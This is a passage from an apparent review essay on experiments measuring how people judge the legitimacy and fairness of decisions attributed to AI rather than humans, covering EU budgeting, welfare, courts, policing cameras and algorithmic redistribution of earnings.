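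Polls are most useful for predicting whether people would choose an AI ruler. None of these surveys found a majority for giving an AI the final say over a country's laws, even though several questions made the idea more attractive than it might be in practice. Polls are much less useful for predicting whether people would accept an AI already in power. Voters regularly accept a president they voted against because they think the election gave the winner a right to govern. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should never make the rules might accept an AI ruler for a similar reason if her country had adopted it lawfully, and someone who welcomes the idea today might reject the AI after its first unpopular decision.

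## Experiments that attribute the same government decision to a human or an AI

A poll respondent who rejects rule by AI might dislike having a machine in charge, expect it to decide badly, or want to keep her vote. Researchers use vignette experiments to find out how much the machine itself matters. Participants read about a situation and rate it, and researchers randomly vary one detail, such as who makes the decision.

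Suppose a thousand people read about the woman who applied for housing benefit. Half of them, chosen at random, read that an official refused her claim, and the other half read that a program refused it. Her income, the rules and the wording of the letter are the same in both versions. Because the split is random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else. If the second group rates the refusal as clearly less fair, the mention of the program is almost certainly the cause. The human–AI gap is this difference between the groups' ratings of legitimacy, fairness or acceptance.

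The method controls what people read, but they may still make different assumptions about a human and a program. For example, they may assume that nobody will hear an appeal against a program's decision. The gap would then partly reflect that assumption, and it could shrink if the program turned out to have a good appeals system.

The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research on public-sector hiring in which people who considered AI as an alternative became more critical of human recruiters. In most vignette experiments, participants who read about a human decision-maker have no reason to think about AI, so they may judge the human less harshly than they would if they had to choose between the two.

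### An AI that divides the EU budget

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich ran an early experiment of this kind on a major political decision, the European Union's annual budget. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) later used much of the same design to study the siting of wind turbines.

In the budget experiment, 572 people in Germany read a text of about 250 words on how the EU divides its money, with a pie chart of the amounts for each policy area. Everyone saw the same budget, and only the last paragraph, which described who decided it, differed. In one version, EU politicians decided alone, as they do now. In another, an AI system decided alone (full delegation). In the third, a hybrid, the AI made suggestions and politicians passed them. Both AI versions mentioned using all available data to deliver optimal results, without defining "optimal".

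Participants then rated the decision's input, throughput and output legitimacy from 1 to 5. Output legitimacy had two measures: whether the process would achieve four of the EU's goals, such as better transport links and a cleaner environment, and whether participants accepted the decision.

The table shows how far each AI version scored above or below the human version in the budget experiment and the later wind-power experiment.

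| Measure | EU budget: AI decides alone | EU budget: AI suggests, politicians decide | Wind power: AI suggests, officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a say (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Quality of the process (throughput) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Achieving goals (output) | −0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Accepting the decision (output) | −0.35 | +0.03 | −0.06 |

All the differences for the AI that decided alone are distinguishable from zero, but for the hybrid decisions, only the differences in having a say are.

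Starke and Lünich expected the AI to do better than politicians on both measures of output, because people often think of algorithms as objective and accurate. Instead, participants thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals if an AI had chosen it. An AI could therefore govern well and get little credit for it, at least at first. But the experiment can't show how people would treat an AI they considered more competent than politicians, because a promise of optimal results from an unexplained system did not convince these participants that it was.

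The gaps are modest, at most half a point on a five-point scale. Politicians also scored low on having a say, averaging 1.90, so the AI could not score much lower. Some participants may not have pictured full delegation. People who had read that the AI decided alone still rated the size of politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5 on average. Perhaps they assumed that politicians had commissioned the system and could switch it off. An AI that nobody could switch off might have scored worse.

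The participants were unpaid volunteers from an academic survey panel, and 59% had been through higher education. The result also predates the release of ChatGPT by more than three years.

### What a human signature changes

The wind-power experiment had a larger sample of 1,205 people, with quotas for age, gender and education that brought it closer to the German population. Participants read about the choice of sites for new turbines, which often leads to lawsuits in Germany. An AI proposed the sites in the hybrid version, and a citizens' council chose them in the human version. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the sites.

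People again thought the hybrid decision gave them less of a say than the human one, but rated the two about the same on everything else. The sample was large enough for the 95% confidence intervals to exclude the hybrid process scoring more than about 0.11 points below the human one on quality, or more than 0.17 points below it on acceptance.

The human version was unusually democratic, because German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils. Surprisingly, the council still scored only 0.23 points higher on having a say. The AI in the story did use data on local acceptance, though nobody invited residents to a meeting. Lünich and colleagues suggest that the gap might be smaller if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning office. They also acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of AI, because the two versions also differed in how citizens took part. They did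 not test an AI that decided alone, so the finding on full delegation still depends on the budget experiment.

To test whether a sense of national danger would change people's view of AI, the researchers also had half the participants read a quotation from Germany's economy minister, who called energy a weapon in an economic conflict. The quotation had no detectable effect. However, the survey ran five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many people already saw energy as a security matter. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether an emergency could make people more willing to hand power to an AI.

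*Algorithmic governance* reports experiments on child protection decisions in Finland with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Here too, decisions seemed more legitimate when a human had discretion over them. They also seemed more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent.

These results suggest that people will accept a good deal of AI involvement if a human makes the final decision. They do not show how much the human has to do for people to accept the arrangement. Participants in the two German experiments read that politicians or officials approved the AI's proposals, but not how often they rejected one. If the politicians or officials approved every proposal, the AI would be ruling in practice, and people might stop accepting the arrangement when they found out.

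### Efficiency and the feeling of control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave about 1,200 people in the UK three short texts to read, on tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, participants were randomly assigned to read about a service run by humans, one that used AI, or one that used AI and had a serious drawback.

The human services were slow. Tax officials checked each return by hand, found the work tedious and sometimes made mistakes, and a welfare claim often took four to six weeks. With AI, the tax office checked a return in seconds and paid refunds much sooner. The experiment changed the speed of the service as well as who provided it, so it measures what people think of AI when it brings a clear improvement. This is closer to the case of a competent AI ruler than the vague promise in the budget experiment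 was.

Reading about the efficient AI raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also increased their sense of losing control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. Both effects appeared for taxes, welfare and bail.

The wording of the survey questions probably explains part of both effects. One of the two questions on trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and the participants had just read that it was quick. One of the questions on control was whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect people's lives, and software that checks tax returns fits that description. The trade-off is still plausible, and a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect on control.

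The drawbacks had much larger effects. Some participants read that the state had become so dependent on AI that it could hardly go back to human staff. A second group read that nobody could find out how the AI reached its decisions. A third read that officials had to sign every tax assessment but had no time to check them, which made the human a "mere rubber stamp", and that the AI also reviewed the first round of objections. All three drawbacks raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust in government below its level for the slow human service, even though the texts still listed the benefits of AI. About two-thirds or more of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

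The texts do not allow a clean comparison of how much people care about process and about efficiency. They are strongly worded (one describes a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus"), and they mention mistakes and possible favouritism towards the rich as well as poor procedures. Wuttke and colleagues also did not test a human tax office that ignored appeals, which might have annoyed people just as much.

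How these participants reacted to dependency is still a bad sign for whether people would accept an AI ruler. They objected to a state that could not easily do without software for tasks such as checking tax returns, and people ruled by an AI might depend on it for almost everything.

### How much accuracy buys

If competence can make up for a poor process, people should accept a less accountable system when it makes fewer mistakes. Testing this requires an experiment that varies accuracy and procedure separately.

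Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used a conjoint experiment in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. In this design, participants see two options side by side, each with several randomly chosen features, and pick the one they prefer. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to an option's chance of being picked.

In December 2019, about 2,100 people in the UK compared systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. In every system, AI made between 25% and 100% of the decision, and a human administrator made the rest. For parking permits, half the participants read that local officials had little discretion. The other half read that officials had a lot, because permits depended on people's needs and caring responsibilities. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered a system's chance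 of being picked, in percentage points.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

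Greater accuracy made a system much more popular. If the effects of accuracy and appeals simply add up, a visa system that was 99% accurate and allowed no appeals would be more popular than one that was 80% accurate and allowed them. For parking permits that depended on need, the two systems would be about equally popular. For visas, but not for parking permits, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% would roughly make up for the loss of appeals. These estimates are only a guide, because the effects may not add up. The right to appeal should matter less when the system makes one mistake in a hundred than when it makes one in five.

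In a separate rating, people also judged accurate systems to be fairer. An accuracy of 99% raised fairness ratings at least as much as the lack of an appeal lowered them. This blurs the line between output and throughput legitimacy, since people apparently see correct decisions as part of treating applicants fairly.

Human involvement mattered much less than it did in the German experiments. Horvath and colleagues expected it to make people more tolerant of inaccurate or secretive systems, but found little sign that it did. Where officials had a lot of discretion, participants slightly preferred a 25% human share to none, but larger shares did not increase support further, perhaps because participants suspected that officials would play favourites. The results may also differ from the German ones because participants saw accuracy, cost and appeals in a table, whereas those in the budget experiment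 had to guess. If people like human involvement mostly because they expect it to prevent mistakes, they should care less about it once they know the error rate.

This is the most encouraging evidence here that competence can win acceptance, but it comes from permit offices, where rules can settle who qualifies. A government's budget can't be scored as 99% accurate. The participants also had to choose between two AI systems, so we know which AI they preferred but not whether they would have preferred none.

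People's judgments also depend on whether a decision helps or harms them. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three experiments with 1,135 people in China on the accountability and effectiveness of AI in government. Effectiveness played a greater role in perceived legitimacy when the AI's decision benefited people, and accountability mattered most when the decision harmed them. This might help explain why, in the British results, appeals mattered most relative to accuracy for parking permits. Many British residents could be refused a parking permit, but few will ever apply for a British visa.

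If this pattern holds more widely, an AI ruler's competence would do most to win over people who were already doing well under it. Someone whose claim it had refused, such as a housing applicant, would want to know who was answerable for the refusal.

### Who should answer for the AI

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 978 people in China. Participants imagined that they were about to receive a welfare payment. An AI would calculate the amount and staff at the local social security bureau would confirm it. The researchers varied who would be accountable for the system: the AI itself, the company's developers or the officials who operated it. They also varied who made up the supervisory group: political leaders, experts or citizens. Each participant read three versions and rated their fairness, acceptability and trustworthiness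 on seven-point scales.

Participants trusted the arrangement about 0.1 points more when humans were accountable for it than when the AI was, and about 0.3 points more when officials were accountable than when developers were. Supervision by citizens scored 0.12 points higher than supervision by political leaders and 0.18 points higher than supervision by experts. Wang and colleagues had expected supervision by experts to score highest because experts would understand the technology, but suggest that Chinese citizens may see experts as too close to the government.

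All these effects are small, and many people may barely notice such arrangements. About a third of the 1,672 people recruited failed a question about who had to answer to whom, and the researchers excluded them. But nothing went wrong in the story, and people usually take more interest in who is responsible after a mistake.

In an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame attribution* found that people blamed the authorities less for an error if an AI had made it or helped to make it. Officials therefore have a reason to let AI make unpopular decisions, even though citizens would rather have officials answer for those decisions. An AI that ruled alone could not avoid blame this way.

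### Which decisions people would leave to an AI

In three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024), British participants wanted AI to have some influence on public decisions, but considerably less than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself. They also thought AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than any of the human groups did. Like human experts, AI added mostly output legitimacy.

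People seem to regard AI as a kind of junior expert. They expect it to improve results, as supporters of AI rule would hope, but they do not conclude that it should have as much influence as an economist or an engineer. In 2024, this may have been a reasonable judgement of what AI could do. If so, people might give AI more influence as it improved. If they would still rank it below human experts however good it became, competence would not be the main obstacle to their accepting its authority.

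The participants found AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. This may partly explain why full delegation did badly in the budget experiment, since dividing money between farmers, scientists and environmental protection is highly ideological.

Evidence is mixed on whether people accept AI more readily when little is at stake. In Wuttke's experiment, the effects on trust and control appeared both for tax returns and for bail, where a mistake can put someone in jail. Lünich and colleagues cite research by Araujo and others in which people saw automated decisions as fairer than human ones in high-impact areas such as health and justice. They also cite a study by Nagtegaal in which people preferred human decisions in complex cases because they thought humans could adapt to unusual circumstances. Complexity may therefore matter more than stakes. A parking fine is both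 simple and minor, so a preference for AI in such cases does not show whether people care about the simplicity or the low stakes. Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, note that earlier research mostly examined stakes separately from the division of work between humans and AI, so little is known about how the two combine.

### From a short text to a government

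Participants in these experiments only read about decisions, and none of them lost a home, a visa or a refund. In the Swedish experiments on class money, students who imagined a decision cared more about getting their way than students who were deciding about real money. Imagined decisions could also distort the human–AI gap, though the direction isn't obvious. A reader loses nothing by objecting to an AI, whereas an applicant who needs money by Friday may care only about speed. But a reader may also forgive an AI for a refusal that would infuriate the applicant.

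Most of the evidence also comes from rich Western countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which 28% covered the United States, about 10% Germany, 9% the UK and 8% China. The Chinese experiments described here suggest that people outside the West also care about accountability, but none compared a human decision with the same decision by an AI ruler. People who distrust their courts or have to bribe their officials might not feel the same loss if a machine replaced those courts or officials.

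The experiments are also dated. Participants in the budget and permit experiments had to imagine AI in 2019, and Horvath and colleagues described it to them as "a set of rules" for processing data automatically. Someone who now discusses her medical results with a chatbot may picture an AI that listens and explains itself. She may think better of its procedures as a result, or worse if she has caught it in too many mistakes. Familiarity with AI had not removed the worry about control by 2025, when Wuttke and colleagues published their results, but their texts described fast office software rather than an AI that people could talk to.

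Even the experiment on the EU budget does not test rule by an AI, because it covers one decision within a system that elected politicians still run. Biały and colleagues found almost no research on attitudes toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. A more direct test would show participants a long record of an AI's decisions and their results, including some failures, and then ask them to accept a decision they disliked. Some participants would see the same record attributed to a human government, to test whether people give an AI as much credit for the same results.

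## Experiments on why people object to a non-human decision-maker

The housing applicant could object to the program because she expects it to make mistakes, because nobody can tell her how it works, or because she doubts that a machine can care whether she has somewhere to live. Or she may want a person to decide, however good the program is. A better program could in principle answer most of these objections, but not the last one.

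Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, reduces such reasons to two. People may believe that machines are worse at a task, or they may dislike accepting a machine's work even when it is just as good. In simplified form, someone in Antoniou's model approves a piece of work if

*w* × evidence + (1 − *w*) × reputation ≥ distaste

"Evidence" is what she can see of this work's quality, "reputation" is how good she thinks humans or machines generally are, and "distaste" is how much she minds the source. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the evidence gets clearer. When the evidence is very clear, reputation hardly matters, but distaste matters just as much. So if a human–AI gap disappears once people have good information, it came from doubts about ability, but if it remains, at least part of it is distaste.

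To test the model, Antoniou asked participants to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct. Some participants read that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. The experiment used both objective and subjective questions because doubts about ability should matter most on subjective ones, where the evidence is least clear. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. But nobody has to obey an answer to an economics question, and people who are willing to learn from a chatbot may still object to a machine deciding whether they go to prison.

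### Machines that decide about life and death

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, studied decisions with more at stake. In most of their nine studies, a few hundred people in the United States and Canada read online about a decision made by either a human or a machine. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide.

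| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the surgery story, a boy faces permanent paralysis. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The computer that decided to operate scored slightly lower when the boy recovered than the doctor did when the boy died. This comparison is rough because the two results come from separate experiments and the story in which the boy died also praised the doctor's compassion.

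People could see that the machine's decision had worked, so in Antoniou's terms the remaining gap looks like distaste. However, one recovery is weak evidence of the machine's ability, because the boy had a 95% chance of surviving the operation and the decision would probably have seemed right whoever made it.

Bigman and Gray tested ability more directly by telling people how often each decision-maker's choices turned out well. In one version, participants chose between the doctor and the computer. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%.

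In another version, each participant rated only one decision-maker. The computer averaged 2.49 and the doctor 2.94, and a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no detectable difference to either rating. Since this was true of the doctor too, the result doesn't show that people ignore competence specifically in machines. Participants seem to have found a success rate hard to judge without a second decision-maker for comparison, even though they had all read that doctors average 75%.

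A referendum on replacing a government with an AI would be like the first version, because voters would compare two candidates. People who had lived under the AI for decades would be more like the participants who rated one decision-maker alone. A better record might therefore do more to bring an AI to power than to keep people satisfied with it, unless they could see how human governments were doing elsewhere.

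Bigman and Gray think the aversion arises partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. They asked participants how much each decision-maker could think, plan and communicate ("agency") and how much it could feel things such as pain, fear and happiness ("experience"). Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and a human committee 3.88 and 3.70. These perceptions statistically accounted for most of the gap in permissibility. For the successful operation, only agency made a detectable contribution.

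Bigman and Gray also tried to make the computer seem warmer. Some participants heard it describe its emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive computer scored 2.43 for permissibility and the flat one scored 2.29, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest that a machine that appears to feel may unsettle people, which would cancel out any benefit. The test was weak because the expressive computer still scored only 1.95 out of 5 for experience. People who now confide in chatbots might react differently.

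### Tasks that seem to need human judgement

People may object less to a machine when the task looks like calculation. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In their later summary, *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect algorithms to do badly at work that humans approach through feeling.

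How objective a task seems is easy to change. Boston University's summary of the research describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date. Across four laboratory studies and two field studies, Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more emotionally human. This conflicts with the failure of the expressive computer, perhaps because choosing a date is less serious than risking a child's life.

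An AI government could likewise present a tax reform as a calculation. Many people might then accept it more readily, although the reform would be no better and would still take money from some people to give to others. That acceptance might not last if opponents pointed this out.

A Hungarian experiment fits the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people about decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment. Participants put more trust in decisions that involved humans, except in investment, where success is easy to measure. The gap was smaller among participants who understood AI well and among those who had few worries about privacy.

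### Robot judges

Courts are a harder test for machines because people expect a judge to listen to them as well as to be right. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two large experiments with American participants. The first, with 1,710 people, concerned a man who unsuccessfully sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a light sentence for manslaughter.

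The researchers randomly varied three things about the case:

- A human or an algorithm decided it. The text described both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or didn't. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- The reasoning was either a flowchart that anyone could follow and repeat, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

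Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points and both had almost the same benefits as before.

People valued a hearing with the algorithm, even though it meant talking to a computer. An algorithm that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning scored about as high as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It works only if the human judge offers less, because these features helped the human judge at least as much. An algorithm could therefore match a benefits official who decides on paper and gives no clear explanation, but it would still trail a judge who listened to the applicant and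 explained the decision well.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the type of case affected the gap, which seems to contradict Castelo and colleagues. But the estimated gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, the order Castelo's theory would predict. The experiment was too small to establish whether the type of case matters. Its results are compatible with a gap for sentencing anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger than the gap for the camera.

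The researchers in the bail experiment also estimated which beliefs accounted for the gap. Participants had judged how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether he would feel he had been able to make his case.

| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap it accounted for |
|---|---|
| How often it is correct | 29% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27% |
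| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12% |
| Whether John felt he had a voice | 2% |

If these figures are right, the gap comes mostly from doubts about competence, and a better AI could close much of it. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though they had been told it was accurate, so they might need to see a record of its decisions. But the figures depend on strong assumptions. Some participants may have rated the robot judge lower on every question, including accuracy, because they disliked the idea of one.

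A later study gives some reason to suspect this. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and again found that people saw machine judging as less fair. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. Such a brief review can't make a recommendation much more accurate or thorough, but participants may have assumed it would catch the worst mistakes. Or they may have wanted a person to be responsible for the decision, which a more accurate AI would not provide. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token supervision makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

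Explanations can help even when no human is involved in the decision. Henning and Langenbach (2026), in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people about refugee placement, daycare places and university admissions. The machine seemed less fair than a human in all three areas, but decisions seemed fairer when the reasons given dealt with the individual case. A language model could write such reasons for every applicant, which few public offices have the staff to do. But unless somebody checked, applicants would not know whether those reasons had actually produced the decision.

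People object less when the AI only advises a court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* reports an experiment by Brian Flanagan and others with 2,246 Kenyans. In one of its four stories, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although the law forbids riding there. The court reaches its verdict using legal research from either a human researcher or a "special computer program". Overall, participants thought the verdict equally legitimate either way, and only one story produced a small bias against the program. This is useful evidence from outside the West, but a judge still made the decision.

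The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that people may come to accept full AI judges. Litigants would not have to worry that the judge was friends with the other side's lawyer or wanted re-election, and cheap, quick rulings would appeal to people who can't afford the present system. First reactions may be a poor guide, since people were once uneasy about life insurance and in vitro fertilisation.

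### When people distrust the human

The human–AI gap also depends on which human the machine would replace. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, gave 116 Black and 278 white participants a made-up news story about a local government deciding whether to post a police officer or install a red-light camera at a problem junction. Half saw a photograph of two Black officers beside the story, and the other half saw two white officers.

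Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* reports that 43% of Black participants preferred the camera when the officers pictured were Black, and 59% when they were white. The officers' race made no significant difference to white participants. With only 116 Black participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. But because the camera was the same in both versions, the design isolates the effect of people's view of the human alternative, which most studies miss.

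Black participants who saw white officers were also more likely to count the risk of a search as one of the two most important factors for fairness (36%, against 16% of those who saw Black officers). A camera can't search a car, so part of its appeal may have been that it had less power than an officer, rather than that it judged drivers better. An AI ruler would have more power than any officer, so it would not necessarily have the same appeal.

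In another experiment, researchers told some participants that traffic cameras could reduce racial bias in policing. The researchers surveyed 1,468 American adults, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool*. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* reports that this description multiplied the odds of supporting cameras by 1.88. If half of people supported them before, this would raise support to about 65%, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

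People who distrust officials don't always prefer machines. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked people who should review welfare applications. Black participants preferred a Black official to an AI, but had no clear preference between an AI and other officials. Overall, participants expected the AI to be more efficient but less equitable. In the 2026 study of robot judges, human review closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Some of them may have distrusted judges, which would have made a judge's approval less reassuring.

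Miller and Keiser's participants compared a camera with particular officers who might stop them, whereas the polls asked about government in general. This difference may explain why people in the polls who distrusted their government were not especially keen on AI. People would probably be most willing to accept an AI if it replaced a specific human authority they wanted to escape, such as a corrupt local judge, and only for as long as they remembered that authority.

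### What a better AI could change

The table sets out how researchers have tested each possible cause. The last column is a judgement based on the results.

| Possible cause | Test | Result | Could a better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of mistakes | Give the machine a better success rate than the doctor | Share choosing the machine rose from 7% to 72%, but ratings of the machine alone did not change | Largely, if people can compare records |
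| Opacity | Replace complex reasoning with a flowchart | Fairness rose by about 0.3 points out of 7 | Yes, if it can explain itself simply and truthfully |
| No chance to speak | Add a hearing | Fairness rose by about 0.3 points out of 7 | Yes |
| Coldness | Give the machine an expressive voice | No detectable effect on permissibility | Unclear, because the voice barely made it seem able to feel |
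| Subjective task | Describe dating advice as a matter of data | More people clicked on the advertisement | Partly, but political choices would still involve values |
| No human responsible | Add a human reviewer with the final say | The gap closed, though only partly among Black liberals | No, although a law could make somebody answer for it |
| Trust in the human alternative | Change the race of the officers pictured | Black participants' preference for the camera rose from 43% to 59% | No, because it depends on the human |

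None of these experiments held all the causes constant at once, so it is uncertain how much of the objection would remain if one did. In the bail experiment, the four beliefs left about 30% of the gap unexplained, or less than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. In the parole study, about 40% of a much larger gap remained after Bigman and Gray accounted for how well the computer seemed to think and feel. In the surgery study, 28% of participants chose the doctor even though the computer was right 95% of the time and the doctor only 75%.

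Some of that 28% may have doubted the figures. Others may have believed, like many respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, that humans should make decisions that affect humans, in which case a better machine would not change their minds.

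## Experiments in which an algorithm's decisions have real consequences

People who say in a survey that a human should decide might act differently when their own wages are at stake. They might choose whichever decision-maker they expect to pay them more, or find that they mind the machine more than they had supposed. For instance, the Swedish students who divided real class money cared less about getting their way than those who only imagined dividing it.

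Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of acceptance. A worker may acquiesce to an algorithm's decisions simply because they need the job. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments and notes that some people hand decisions to an AI to reduce their exposure to blame for the outcome.

### Choosing who divides the money

Taxes and benefits take money from some people and give it to others, and nobody can look up the correct amount. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recreated this problem on a small scale. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, took part online through the University of Hamburg. Twenty served as human decision-makers. The other 192 earned tokens through a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers later exchanged the tokens for euros.

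The researchers then put these 192 people into pairs and showed them what each had earned. Both chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens, and if they disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. The human was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to "make a fair decision". Participants read that the algorithm would apply what several hundred people in a survey had considered fair. It chose at random, with each option weighted by the share of respondents who had picked it. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of respondents had left the tokens alone, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. Everyone did this six times with different partners.

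Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to prefer the human unless they feared favouritism. To test this, they had everyone pick the nicer of two paintings at the start, and in some sessions they revealed these choices, so that a human could favour people who shared his taste. Revealing the choices made no difference. Even people who had picked the same painting as the human, when their partner had not, chose the algorithm 63% of the time.

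A shared taste in paintings is a weak basis for favouritism, however, and people may react differently to discrimination they have experienced in real life. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Avery and others, who told some applicants for a technology job that an AI would evaluate them. This raised the share of women who completed the application by about 30 percentage points relative to men. But in an experiment by Irlenbusch and others, using AI in hiring reduced applications, especially from less competitive women.

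After the six rounds, the Hamburg participants saw what had happened to their tokens and rated each decision on seven-point scales. After the researchers allowed for how much each person had gained or lost, human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both satisfaction and fairness, though the difference in fairness was of borderline statistical significance. In the 2022 version of *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan reported that people were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions but judged them as fair as the human ones.

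Participants most disliked decisions that followed no recognisable principle. They tolerated a decision that went against their own idea of fairness as long as it followed one, such as sharing everything equally or sharing only the proceeds of luck. The algorithm drew its lottery separately for each kind of token, so it might split what two people had earned through effort but let one of them keep everything from a lucky coin toss. About 13% of its decisions followed no common principle, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Such a decision lowered fairness ratings by 1.4 points, whether a human or the algorithm made it.

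Chugunova and Luhan's estimates imply that the gap in fairness ratings would have shrunk by only about half if the algorithm had made no incoherent decisions, because people also preferred the human's decisions when both were equally coherent. Chugunova and Luhan nevertheless expect that a more consistent algorithm would probably overcome the lower ratings.

Why most participants chose the algorithm is still unclear. Neither fear of bias nor dislike of risk predicted their choices. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that people may have expected the algorithm to treat everyone by the same rules, but they call this speculation. The description of the two options may also have mattered. The algorithm represented the views of several hundred people and the human represented one, so some participants may have been choosing public opinion over a stranger's opinion. Chugunova and Luhan defend the comparison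 by arguing that most real algorithms draw on large amounts of data and many real managers decide alone. An AI ruler with its own view of fairness would not have the advantage of representing more people than an elected parliament does.

Self-interest may also have played a part. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. In research by Fumagalli and others, cited by Irlenbusch, high-performing workers instead preferred an algorithm to make hiring decisions because they thought it would reward merit. Perhaps both groups chose the decision-maker they expected to let them keep what they had earned.

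Chugunova and Luhan ran further sessions in which participants could not choose the decision-maker, and these people were just as satisfied with the result as those who had chosen. Getting the decision-maker they wanted made no difference to people's satisfaction either. A vote to install an AI might therefore do little to make people happier with its individual decisions, even though most Europeans say that governments should seek approval before using AI. A vote could still affect whether people think the AI has a right to decide, which these participants did not rate.

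### Working for an algorithm

An algorithm can make a good manager when the work is routine. The 2022 version of *Ruled by robots* describes a field experiment by Bai and others in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collected items from shelves. Some got their lists of items from a human manager and others from a computer terminal. Those who used the terminal thought the lists were fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently.

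The result was different when an algorithm judged the workers themselves. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that also tested whether working for an algorithm changes people's opinions about AI in government. In 2023 they hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,502 completed the study. The workers first said whether they supported using algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols.

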